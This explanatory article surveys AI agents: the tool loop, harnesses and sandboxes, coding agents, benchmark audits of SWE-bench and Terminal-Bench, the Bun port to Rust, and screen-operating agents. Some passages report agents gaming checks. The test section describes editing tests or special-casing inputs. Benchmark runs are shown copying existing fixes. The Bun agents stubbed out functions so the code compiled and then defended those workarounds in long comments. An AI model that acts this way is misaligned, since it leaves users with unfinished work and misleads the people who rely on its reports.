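# AI agents from coding assistants to computer use to packaged workflows

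## What an AI agent is and the three kinds of work it has taken on

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal by choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. On its own, a language model only takes in text or pictures and produces text, so it cannot open a file or send an email. To make an agent, developers add software that carries out the actions the model describes and feeds back the results. Programmers were the first to get much use out of agents, for writing and correcting code. Developers then built agents that operate ordinary programs through the screen, and companies now sell ready-made agents for office jobs such as closing the month's accounts.

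Willison complained in *Building effective agents* that most people who use the word "agent" assume everyone else shares their definition. He was recommending an Anthropic essay of the same title, in which Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang define agents by distinguishing them from workflows. In a workflow, a developer writes the sequence of steps in advance and calls on the model at fixed points. In an agent, the model chooses the next step. These terms can be confusing because the packaged workflows that companies now sell are mostly agents in Schluntz and Zhang's sense. The seller or the customer sets the instructions, data access and permissions, but the model still chooses the steps.

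### Once round the loop

Suppose someone has a folder of forty photographed receipts, with names like IMG_2041.jpg, and wants each file named after its date, shop and amount. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the terminal (the window in which programmers type commands). The receipts would go through such a loop roughly like this:

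1. The user types the goal: rename every receipt in this folder by date, shop and amount.
2. The harness, which is the software around the model, assembles the context. It places the user's sentence after a good deal of other text: standing instructions from the developer, a list of available tools, the rules on permissions and the location of the folder.
3. The model takes in all of this and produces a tool call, a short structured request such as "list the files in this folder". The model itself runs nothing.
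4. The harness runs the command and appends the result, forty file names, to the text.
5. The harness sends the lengthened text back to the model, which chooses again. It asks to open IMG_2041.jpg, finds a café bill of 3 March for 14.20, and asks to rename the file accordingly. The loop goes on like this through the folder.
6. At some point the model produces an ordinary message instead of a tool call: "I have renamed 40 receipts." The harness treats this as the end of the turn and hands control back to the user.

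The loop ends when the model writes a closing message, and nothing in that step checks whether the folder is in order. The agent stays on course by using the result of each action, which Schluntz and Zhang call "ground truth" from the environment. If a rename fails, an error message is added to the text and the model can try something else. Schluntz and Zhang add that developers often set a further stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds, so that an agent making no progress does not run forever.

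The tool's feedback may not reveal a mistake. Suppose the folder holds two receipts from the same café, for the same amount, on the same day, and the model gives both files the same name. On a Mac or Linux machine, the usual rename command will by default overwrite the first file with the second and print nothing. The model gets no sign that anything went wrong, so its final message still gives the number as 40, although the folder now holds 39 files.

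Codex also resends the whole conversation with every call. If each round adds about the same amount of text, the total sent over *n* rounds grows with *n*(*n* + 1)/2. Eighty rounds (one to open and one to rename each receipt) would mean sending 3,240 rounds' worth of text. Bolin says reusing earlier computation makes the model's computation grow roughly linearly instead. The context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle in one call, is a harder limit, which an agent could reach by making hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. When the conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter stand-in, so an agent on a long job works partly from a condensed version of its history.

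### What the harness controls

The harness determines what a model can do, because the model can act only through the tools it has. It also affects how often the agent gets things right. When Schluntz and Zhang were building a coding agent, the model made mistakes with file paths written relative to the current folder after the agent had changed folders. They changed the tool to accept only full paths, and the mistakes stopped. They spent more time on the tools than on the overall instructions.

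Harnesses also set limits, mainly through a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files, networks and accounts an agent can reach. In Codex, Bolin explains, the sandbox applies only to the built-in tool for running commands, and tools that the user adds from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits. Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for office work, runs in a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside the real one), according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), and the user chooses which folders it may open. It can still do harm inside those folders, and the sandbox would not restore a lost file. The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026), warns that Claude can delete local files if instructed to, and that it might misinterpret an instruction.

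### Suggesting and acting

The early Copilot, introduced by GitHub (2021), was a coding assistant. It suggested "whole lines or entire functions" as a programmer typed, and the programmer read each suggestion and kept or discarded it. In *AI Coding Agents Guide*, Batman (2026) distinguishes coding agents from assistants by their ability to execute work as well as suggest it. An agent edits files, runs commands and evaluates the results before deciding whether more work is needed.

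An AI agent differs from a chatbot in that its output can take effect without a person carrying it out. Producing text doesn't distinguish the two, because a model's tool calls are text too. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, by Sager, Meyer and colleagues, excludes chatbots whose advice a person must carry out but includes systems that write a script for a computer to run directly. The same code can therefore be advice if a person has to run it and an action if the computer runs it directly.

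Somebody has the chance to see every error an assistant makes before it takes effect, while an agent's errors may take effect before anyone sees them. Batman sorts coding agents by where they fall between these two cases. In an editor, the programmer accepts or rejects each visible change. In a terminal, the user generally approves each step, though some products offer a mode that asks less often. A cloud agent works on a remote machine and later returns a finished set of changes. The same product can often run in all of these ways, so calling something "an agent" does not establish how closely anyone is watching it.

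### Three stages

The three kinds of work differ mainly in what the agent can access, which is a better guide to the risks than how capable its model is.

A coding agent works in a code repository, the files that make up a program. Repositories usually keep a history of every change, and many come with automated tests. An agent with computer use can operate any program that has a screen, because it works as a person does, with simulated clicks and keystrokes. Sager and colleagues give the example of a phone user who asks an agent to propose meeting dates and email them. A packaged workflow handles a business process, with its data and permissions. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026), for instance, describes a shared agent that a team builds once and uses together, within limits the organisation sets.

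All three kinds of agent could handle the receipts. A coding agent renames the files with commands. An agent with computer use could type the amounts into an expenses program that has no other way to enter them. A packaged workflow would collect the receipts from the company's mail every month, match them to card payments and submit the claims for reimbursement. A misread amount would then cause someone to be paid the wrong sum, rather than just leaving a file with the wrong name.

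The main dates run as follows:

- June 2021: GitHub opened a technical preview of Copilot.
- 2024: Anthropic was among the first companies with a commercial prototype for computer use, in the account of Sager and colleagues.
- April 2025: OpenAI launched Codex CLI, by Bolin's dating.
- October 2025: Anthropic introduced skills, folders of written instructions that an agent loads when a task calls for them.
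- 12 January 2026: Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview.
- 23 March 2026: Anthropic added computer use to Cowork and to Claude Code, its coding agent.
- 22 April 2026: OpenAI introduced workspace agents.
- 9 July 2026: OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks, in OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026).
- 29 September 2026: OpenAI announced Dots, agents that stay on after the first instruction, as Shivam (2026), in *OpenAI DevDay 2026*, reported.
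- 21 October 2026: Anthropic opened a research preview of Claude Duet, an agent that starts work without waiting for a request.

The later products are largely built from the earlier ones and did not replace them. Anthropic built Cowork on Claude Code after seeing developers use the coding agent for almost everything else. In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*, Willison (2026) says he had already been calling Claude Code a general agent "disguised as a developer tool", because nearly any task on a computer can be done by running commands. OpenAI's workspace agents and ChatGPT Work both run on Codex technology. OpenAI says that Codex has more than 5 million weekly users and that over 1 million people use it for work outside software development. Coding made up only 8.7% of Cowork sessions, according to Anthropic's usage data, reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic’s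 Claude Cowork breaks off the laptop and onto your phone*. These are the companies' own counts, but they fit the design of the products. On a desktop computer, ChatGPT Work can use local files, connect to a company's other programs and click through applications on the screen, all within one task.

By the autumn of 2026, even the separate product names were disappearing. Anthropic made Cowork's functions available from any Claude conversation for individual subscribers in September and for large organisations in October (*Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise*, 2026).

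Over the same period, agents began to run for longer with less prompting. Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026) reports that automated tasks in OpenAI's Atlas browser tended to stop after a few minutes in 2025. OpenAI claims that ChatGPT Work can keep working on a project for hours. Since July 2026, Cowork has been able to run scheduled tasks while all of the user's devices are offline, so the user doesn't have to be present to give the agent its goal.

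### Reliability, oversight and three questions

Reliability means doing the task correctly every time. An agent that renames a folder correctly on Monday but loses a file on Tuesday can do the job but isn't reliable. When OpenAI (2026) launched an enterprise product named Presence, it wrote that companies no longer need proof that agents can work, and that the challenge is to make them reliable enough for high-value work. OpenAI is selling a product meant to address this problem, but it is fair to say that the difficulty has shifted from capability to reliability.

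Oversight, which means people noticing and correcting errors, can make up for some unreliability, but it takes work. If the owner of the receipts has to open all forty and compare each with its new name, the agent has saved only the typing. Whether an agent is worth using for a job therefore depends on how its errors show up, who is in a position to notice them, and whether anyone can undo them.

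Mistakes in code are comparatively easy to detect. A broken program often fails a test, and the agent can use that result to fix it. Schluntz and Zhang still consider human review crucial, because a program can pass its tests and not suit the larger system. Office work has fewer such checks. A receipt dated 03/04 may be from March or April depending on the country, and if the agent names the file after the wrong month, nothing in the name will show the mistake.

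Whether a person can spot an agent's error depends on how much of its work they see. Someone who approves each command in a terminal is well placed to spot one, provided they read what they approve. A colleague who receives the finished expense report may never have seen the receipts. Errors can be harder still to spot with Duet, which monitors the user's connected apps and shows only the items it classes as needing attention. According to CNA's *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app*, Anthropic acknowledges that Duet can misjudge urgency. If it wrongly passes over an unpaid invoice, the user gets no message about it.

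A programmer can usually undo an agent's changes by returning the repository to an earlier state. The renamed receipts can also be restored, because the conversation records each old name beside the new one, but the overwritten receipt is gone unless there is a backup. Nobody can recall an email once the recipient has read it. Agent makers have begun to set permissions according to how easily an action can be undone. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App* reports that Duet must ask before it sends messages, makes payments, signs documents or deletes anything, and that some actions, such as trading securities or moving money between accounts, remain restricted even when the user approves.

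## Agents that write and change code

In about three years, coding tools went from finishing a programmer's line to taking on whole tasks. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) sorts them into three generations. The first is autocomplete, as in the early Copilot. The second is "sync" agents, which arrived in early 2025 and work while the developer watches. The third is "async" agents, which work on a task on their own and return when it is finished.

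GitHub introduced its async agent in May 2025. A developer assigns it an issue (a bug report or feature request) as they would to a colleague. The agent starts a virtual machine in the cloud, finds the relevant code, changes it, runs the tests and opens a draft pull request, which is a proposed set of changes that other people can inspect before anyone merges it into the main version of the program. Codex and Claude Code can act as sync or async agents, depending mostly on the task's size and how closely the developer follows it.

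### One bug fix, from issue to pull request

Django, a popular toolkit for building websites in Python, once had a bug in its rules for new usernames. The rules should have allowed only letters, digits and a few symbols, but they also accepted a name with a line break at the end. An agent given only that description might fix it as follows.

The agent reads the issue and searches the repository for "username". It opens one of the results, a file with two nearly identical rules, one for plain English letters and one for letters in any language. Both patterns end in a dollar sign. In Python, a dollar sign matches the end of the text but also the position just before a final line break, so a name that ends in a line break gets through. `\Z` matches only the very end of the text.

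The agent makes that replacement in the first rule, then writes and runs a short test that checks a name with a trailing line break against both rules. The first check passes and the second fails, with a message showing the rule and the name it wrongly accepted. The agent reads the message and makes the same replacement in the second rule. It then reruns the new test along with the project's older tests, in case the change has broken something else.

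When everything passes, the agent writes a summary and opens the pull request. A reviewer sees two changed lines and a new test. On some teams another agent comments on the pull request first, as Batman describes, but a person still decides whether to merge it.

The failed test is what got the second rule fixed. An agent that overwrites one receipt with another gets no such signal.

### Why code came first

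Code is text, so a language model can read and write it without interpreting a screen. Demirer and colleagues attribute the early success of coding tools to code being structured and to the large amount of it available for training.

Tests give an agent quick feedback, often within seconds, and it can run them repeatedly. Mistakes are also easy to undo while the work is in progress, because version control records each set of changes as a "commit" that a programmer can inspect and reverse. An agent can work on a separate branch, a parallel copy of the project, and leave the main version unchanged until someone approves the result.

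Tests also make training less laborious, because nobody has to read the model's attempts. A company can set its model the same programming task many times, run the tests on each attempt and adjust the model so that the choices behind the passing attempts become more likely. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists the parts of a task in Terminal-Bench, a widely used benchmark for agents: a written instruction, a ready-made computing environment, a set of tests and a sample solution. The same parts can serve as an exam question or a training exercise. An automatic test for a good letter to a client would be much harder to write, though coding agents have turned out to be useful for a lot of office work as well.

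### What a passing test can miss

A test covers only what its author thought to check. If the Django test had checked only the first username rule, the agent could have stopped with half the bug unfixed. Tests can also be wrong, and fail a correct solution because it differs from the one the author had in mind.

An agent can also pass a test without solving the problem. If the test checks that the code rejects a username with a trailing line break, the agent could write code that rejects only that exact username, or it could edit the test. Training on test results doesn't discourage this by itself, because a shortcut that passes earns the same reward as a real fix. Developers can remove the easiest shortcuts by hiding the tests from the agent or forbidding it to change them, but an incorrect fix can still pass a weak test.

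### SWE-bench and its audits

SWE-bench, released in 2023, was the best-known measure of coding agents for over two years. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the design. Each problem starts from a resolved issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects, and the Django username bug is among them. The model gets the text of the issue and the repository as it was before the fix, and has to change the code without seeing the tests. Some of the tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, while others already pass and should still pass afterward. The model gets credit for a problem only if every test passes.

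Claude 2, the best of the models first tested on SWE-bench, resolved about 2% of the problems. Flaws in the benchmark caused some of the failures, so OpenAI hired software engineers to check 1,699 of the problems, three to each problem, and kept 500. It published these in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). By February 2026 the best score on these 500 problems was 80.9%, but it had risen only six points in the previous six months.

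OpenAI then looked into whether the models or the problems were to blame for the remaining failures. It took 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts each, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed every one. They found serious defects in 59.4%, or 82 problems:

- In 49 problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a working solution with a differently named function would fail.
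- In 26 problems, the tests checked for things the issue never asked for. One came from a pull request that had fixed three bugs at once. The model saw the description of only one, and often fixed it correctly, but the tests covered all three.
- The other 7 had miscellaneous faults.

OpenAI chose the 138 problems because a strong model struggled with them, so their 59.4% defect rate can't be used to estimate the rate among the other 362. But if no model could legitimately pass the 82 defective problems, the highest legitimate score on the whole benchmark would be 83.6%, and the best models were already within three points of that.

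The benchmark's other flaw is that its problems and solutions are public, so they can end up in a model's training data. OpenAI used GPT-5 to test what three models from different companies had memorized, and all three could reproduce details of some original fixes. Given only the ID of the Django username problem, Gemini 3 Flash produced the wording of the issue and the replacement pattern. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't mention, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the setting from a later version of Django. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

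OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro in less than five months, after estimating that roughly 30% of the benchmark's public tasks were broken. SWE-bench Pro has longer tasks, and the pass rate of leading models on its 731 public ones had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, and OpenAI had these reviewed in two ways. In one review, agents built on Codex investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, which gave 200 broken tasks (27.4%). In the other, five engineers looked at each task, which gave 249 (34.1%). *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an independent audit of the whole set that put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24%.

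Overly strict tests and incomplete or misleading instructions lower scores by making good work fail, while tests that check too little raise them by letting unfinished work pass. The engineers picked weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%. A score of 80.3% means about 587 tasks passed. Even on the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 were sound, so the model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken ones.

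Weak tests probably explain some of those passes, and copying may explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. According to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, researchers at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes on the benchmark involved retrieving the existing fix from the project's history or the web. When Cursor blocked both routes, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. That drop is much smaller than the share of copied answers, which suggests that the model could have solved most of those tasks itself. Looking up an existing fix is sensible at work, but on a benchmark it makes the score close to useless as a measure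 of problem-solving.

### Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of work than SWE-bench. Agents type commands to complete tasks such as compiling programs, training models and configuring systems. When the first version came out in May 2025, the best reported result was 43.2%, for Claude Opus 4 (Terminal-Bench, 2025).

By version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, the leading scores were above 80%. On the Terminal-Bench team's leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in OpenAI's Codex CLI and 78.2% in Terminus 2, a harness the team supplies for any model, so changing the harness made a difference of about five points. A later version of the leaderboard, in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, lists GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI first, with 87.4% in an entry from September 2026.

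This benchmark also needed repairs, and version 2.1 fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. In some, outside software had changed since the team wrote the task. In others, a valid solution couldn't finish within the time or computing power allowed, or the instructions didn't match the tests.

Version 3.0 was much harder. The Terminal-Bench team published scores on it of 34.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 33.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 21.1% for Claude Opus 4.8. For version 4.0, the team removed eight tasks and fixed 19 others, leaving 66 by Snorkel AI's count. It removed two of the eight because every model of the latest generation solved them in all five attempts, and another two because their solutions had become public. As of 24 November 2026, the highest version 4.0 score in AnotherWrapper's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026) is 70.6%, for Claude Sonnet 5.5. AnotherWrapper collects scores from elsewhere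 and doesn't name who ran this test, so I would put less weight on it than on the team's own figures.

The rise from 34% also reflects newer models, a changed set of tasks and longer time limits, so it isn't a clean measure of progress.

*TerminalWorld* (2026) argues more generally that the tasks in such benchmarks often differ from what developers do in a terminal, and that high scores may be a poor guide to routine work. A pass rate also doesn't show how long the tasks are, which METR's time horizons measure.

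### Porting Bun

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes using coding agents to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Zig programmers have to free the computer's memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so regularly caused leaks and crashes in Bun. Rust's compiler, which turns code into something a computer can run, rejects many of these mistakes.

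Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, so he is describing his employer's product. Outsiders can check part of his account, because Claude Code runs on Bun. Willison searched the copy of Claude Code on his own computer and found the names of 563 Rust source files.

The original code was 535,496 lines of Zig in 1,448 files. The port took 11 days, from 3 to 14 May 2026, and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, and says that in practice the team would never have done it.

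He spent about three hours working out with Claude how patterns in Zig should translate into Rust, and had it write up the results as a guide. Then he tried the process on three files before starting on the rest. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewing agents started with a fresh context, without the writing agent's history. At the peak, about 64 agents ran at once and produced 1,300 lines a minute.

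The agents wrote code faster than anyone could read it, so Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching their output for problems. When he found one, he changed the instructions and let the agents redo the work. Early on, agents that shared a folder ran version-control commands that interfered with each other's changes, so he banned those commands. Later he asked for all the code to compile, and agents began replacing functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins, which compiled but left the work undone. The agents also started writing long comments to defend their workarounds, so he told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. The problem stopped within a few hours.

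Sumner could check the result by running the same tests against the old program and the new one, because Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, a third language. Willison calls this a crucial enabling factor. On Linux the tests made nearly 1.4 million checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the port once every test passed on Linux, Mac and Windows, after confirming that the tests were running and that none had been skipped.

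Even so, 19 known bugs that weren't in the Zig version got through, and the team has since fixed them. In one case, necessary work was placed inside a kind of check that Rust removes from the version it builds for users, so that version skipped the work while the version for developers ran normally. Another bug came from a placeholder number that nobody had replaced. It cut the number of long filenames Bun could track from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded that limit.

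The port is strong evidence that agents can do a very large programming job under one person's supervision. But the work was unusually easy to check, because the old program already defined the right behaviour in nearly every case and there were over a million checks to compare the new program with it. A team building a new product has no old version to compare it with and has to decide the right behaviour as it goes along.

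### Much more code, a few more releases

Demirer and colleagues studied how AI coding tools affected the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They identified when each developer first used a tool from Microsoft's internal data and from traces that the tools leave in public repositories. They matched each adopter with a similar developer from exactly one year earlier, because many developers in the same year who appeared not to use AI may have been using it privately. The matched developer also had to be active on the corresponding date. People tend to start using new tools when they are already busy, and without this condition the comparison would have attributed that extra activity to the tools.

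The table gives the estimated change in a developer's weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A release is a version of a program packaged for people to use.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Sync agents | Async agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
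| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | no estimate |

Each column shows the additional effect of one kind of tool. Together, the effects add up to about 180% more commits but only 30% more releases. Async agents can't publish a release themselves, so the researchers didn't estimate their effect on releases separately.

Nobody assigned the tools at random, so some of the increase could still come from developers adopting them at busy times. To test for this, the researchers ran the same analysis on two products without AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect on commits. After developers adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, commits showed a lasting rise of 23%, compared with 109% for sync agents, and some of the Docker rise may be a real benefit of the tool. Other evidence is mixed. Demirer and colleagues cite a randomised trial by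 Becker and colleagues (2025) in which AI tools made experienced developers 19% slower.

Their main explanation for the gap is that people are still needed at the later stages. Somebody has to review the pull requests, fit the changes together and decide when a version is ready. In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. If the earlier output grows by a factor *A* and the human effort stays the same, the output of the next stage grows by a factor of

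(*θA*^*ρ* + 1 − *θ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

Here *θ* is the weight of the incoming work, and *σ* measures how easily more incoming work can make up for a shortage of human effort. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are *θ* = 0.75 and *σ* = 0.25, so *ρ* = −3. With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise the output of the next stage by only 59%. After all five steps from lines of code to releases, the increase would be about 9%.

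The researchers call the model highly stylised, and it assumes the same two values at every stage. It also far underestimates the effect of sync agents on files, commits and pull requests. They take this as a sign that agents help with some of the later stages too, as async agents do when they open pull requests. If so, the gap could narrow as agents take on more of the process, provided human review keeps up.

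The gap may have other causes. Agents tend to write wordy code, which inflates line counts but can't explain why commits rise so much more than releases. Releases also take time, and their increase builds gradually after adoption. Release counts don't measure what each release contains, so a project that publishes once a month will show no increase even if each version contains twice as many improvements. The figures may also be out of date for current agents, because the developers in the study adopted their tools by the end of 2025, and the effect of Claude Code rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model that November.

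The researchers also checked app stores for signs that people used the new software. The number of new apps on Apple's App Store rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. Many of the extra apps may not be very good, or people may have had trouble finding them among so many others, but the data aren't enough to separate these explanations.

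## Agents that operate software through the screen

A coding agent needs files it can edit or a program that accepts typed commands, and plenty of office software offers neither. For example, a supplier's ordering site may exist only as web pages, and an old stock system may have only windows and menus. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* lists internal dashboards, legacy systems and vendor portals as everyday tools that often have no direct connection to Claude.

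Where a connection exists, it may cover only some of what the program can do. An expenses program might let other software read past claims but not submit new ones. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem while building *OSWorld*, a set of desktop tasks for testing agents. Some of the preparation was hard to do through the programs' own interfaces for other software, so they simulated mouse and keyboard input instead. Employees use these programs through the screen, so an agent that can use the screen can in principle do any of that work.

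### Entering one expense

Suppose the café receipt of 3 March for 14.20 has to go into an expenses website. The form has boxes for the date, the merchant and the amount, one below the other, then a category menu and a Submit button. The agent has already filled in the first two boxes. The next cycle goes like this:

1. The harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the model, along with the goal and a record of the earlier steps.
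2. The model interprets the picture as an expense form with the amount still missing.
3. The model chooses its next action, which is to click the Amount box.
4. The model locates the box and writes `click(620, 410)`, meaning 620 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 410 from the top.
5. The harness moves the pointer there and clicks.
6. The harness takes a new screenshot, and the cycle starts again.

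Between the first screenshot and the click, a banner loads at the top of the page and pushes the form down by 60 pixels. The Merchant box is now where the Amount box was, so the click lands there. The new screenshot shows the cursor in the wrong box, but the cursor is only a thin line, and the model misses it and types the amount into the Merchant box.

The next screenshot shows "Café Luna14.20" under Merchant and nothing under Amount. This time the model corrects the mistake. It presses Backspace five times, clicks the Amount box at its new position, 470 pixels from the top, and retypes the figure. Then it picks "Meals" from the menu and clicks Submit.

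The slip cost three extra cycles and did no harm, because the mistake was plainly visible and the agent hadn't yet submitted the form.

### Pixels, page structure and accessibility trees

An agent can work from a picture of the screen, from text that describes what is on it, or from both. For a web page, the text is usually HTML, the code the browser uses to draw the page. For a desktop program, it is the accessibility tree, a structured list of the elements in a window, which screen readers also use to describe the window to blind people.

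| What the agent reads | What it gets | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Whatever a person would see, in any program | Anything further down the page or behind another window; small print, if the harness shrinks the picture |
| HTML | The text, boxes and buttons of a web page, including parts not yet scrolled into view | Text inside pictures; the purpose of a box with no label; a pop-up that covers the button |
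| Accessibility tree | The name, type, position and size of each element | Elements that the program's developers never described |

An agent reading the HTML of the expenses site could have selected the Amount box by its identifier, and the banner would have made no difference.

In 2024, Xie and colleagues got better results from text than from screenshots. GPT-4 completed 12.24% of their tasks using only the accessibility tree, while the related model GPT-4V completed 5.26% using only screenshots. The tree lists each element's position, so the model doesn't have to estimate it from an image. But a complete tree could contain millions of tokens (the word fragments a model reads), so the researchers had to remove most of it before any model could use it.

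Agents that read text do worse on real websites than agents that use images. Sager and colleagues report that text-based agents succeeded on less than 10% of tasks in Mind2Web, a benchmark built from real sites, while agents using images reached up to 38%. Text-based agents do well in artificial test environments where the parts of every page are labeled in the same way. Real pages have missing labels or oddly built tables, and on Windows the accessibility descriptions are often incomplete because developers build programs with many different toolkits.

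The agents in these comparisons used different models, so the results don't isolate the effect of the input. The practical case for screenshots is stronger, because an agent can take one of any program with a window. Sager and colleagues recommend screenshots for general-purpose agents, and Xie and colleagues expected them to prevail in the long run, although they gave poor results at the time.

### Grounding

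Grounding means finding the exact place on the screen that an intended action refers to. It turns "click Submit" into a pair of coordinates. A model can interpret a form correctly and still miss the button, as early models often did.

In one workaround, software drew a numbered box around every button and field, so the model could answer "click 14" instead of estimating a position. This helped less than researchers had hoped. GPT-4V completed 11.77% of OSWorld tasks with numbered boxes and 12.17% with an ordinary screenshot plus the accessibility tree. Xie and colleagues suspected that the boxes cluttered the picture in programs with very many elements, such as the cells of a spreadsheet. Some tasks also required clicking a precise point that no box marked. Sager and colleagues regard numbered boxes as a stopgap until models learn to give coordinates directly.

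Researchers also test grounding separately. In the ScreenSpot tests, described in HackerNoon's *Can Your AI Actually Use a Computer?*, the model gets a screenshot and an instruction and only has to point to the right place. One version uses high-resolution screens from professional software.

More recently, *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often each kind of action moved a task forward. For Claude Opus 4.8, 92.5% of clicks did, but only 74.3% of drags and other pointer movements. The figures for its predecessor, Opus 4.7, were 86.3% and 41.0%. Dragging is probably harder because the start and end points both have to be right. MiniMax M3, a model that anyone can download, made progress with only 39.0% of its clicks and sometimes missed the X when trying to close a window. These figures reflect more than grounding, because an accurate click on the wrong menu also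 counts as no progress.

### Delays and unfamiliar layouts

A screenshot is out of date as soon as something on the screen changes. Sager and colleagues found that most research on these agents assumes the screen stays still between actions, so the harness takes a new screenshot only after the agent acts. Real programs change on their own, for example when an email arrives or a page finishes loading.

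Agents can usually choose to wait, but the model first has to recognise that the software is still working. Suppose the expenses site takes four seconds to process a claim. A screenshot taken right after the agent clicks Submit still shows the filled-in form, so the model may conclude that it missed the button and click again. Unless the site rejects duplicates, the agent will have submitted the same claim twice.

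A redesigned page is less of a problem, because the model looks for the Amount box again each time. Still, some agents do worse on unfamiliar screens. Wang and colleagues set 79 of their 305 tasks in less common versions of Linux, with different-looking desktops. Claude Sonnet 5 completed 60.8% of these, compared with 82.1% of the tasks that tested less common applications. MiniMax M3 completed 10.1% and 40.2%, respectively, while GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the desktop tasks. The two groups contain different tasks, so the layout may not explain the whole difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that unusual desktops are rare in training because there is little commercial reason to include them.

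Ellis's *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks* describes a November 2026 study that found a similar weakness. Agents tested on Windows, Ubuntu, macOS, iOS, Android and the web handled the differences between platforms much worse than people do.

### The cost of many model calls

An agent that looks at the screen after every action needs a model call with at least one screenshot each time. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the paper on a successor to the OSWorld benchmark, reports that the original tasks took people a median of just under two minutes, but leading agents need about 30 steps for each.

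The tasks in OSWorld-Pro are longer, averaging nine subgoals across three or four programs. GPT-5.6 Sol took 53 steps per task and Claude Sonnet 5 took 109. Costs varied far more than success rates. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 74.4% of the tasks at an estimated $0.51 each, while the larger Sol completed 74.8% at $9.56.

Some of an agent's steps achieve nothing. Claude Opus 5 once went 59 steps without progress while doing things unrelated to its goal. Agents also attempt impossible subgoals, such as finding a menu option that doesn't exist. Opus 5 spent an average of 9.5 steps on each impossible subgoal it attempted, and Sonnet 5 spent 39.8.

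Developers can reduce the cost by sending the model fewer old screenshots. Xie and colleagues gave their agents only the three most recent observations and actions, and some of the agents that Sager and colleagues surveyed kept a full list of past actions but only the last two screenshots. The agent may then lose information it needs later, such as the amount on the receipt if it read it several screens ago and never wrote it down.

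Another way to save is to let the model send several actions in one reply. It could click the Amount box, type the figure, choose the category and submit the claim from a single screenshot. On the expenses site, an agent working this way would have typed the amount into the Merchant box and kept clicking in the wrong places before it saw the screen again.

### Robotic process automation

Companies were automating screen work long before language models could read a screenshot. In robotic process automation (RPA), someone writes or records a fixed series of steps, and software replays them for each record. A script for expense claims might open the form, paste the amount from column C of a spreadsheet into the field with a given ID, and click Submit. The script runs quickly and cheaply because it needs no model, and it does the same thing every time. For thousands of similar claims on a form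 that rarely changes, it is probably still a better choice than an agent.

The weakness of RPA is that the script contains the steps but not their purpose. If the site's owner renames a box or adds a confirmation window, the script may stop, or click in the wrong place if it relies on fixed positions, and someone then has to repair it. An agent given the goal can look for the renamed box or deal with the extra window.

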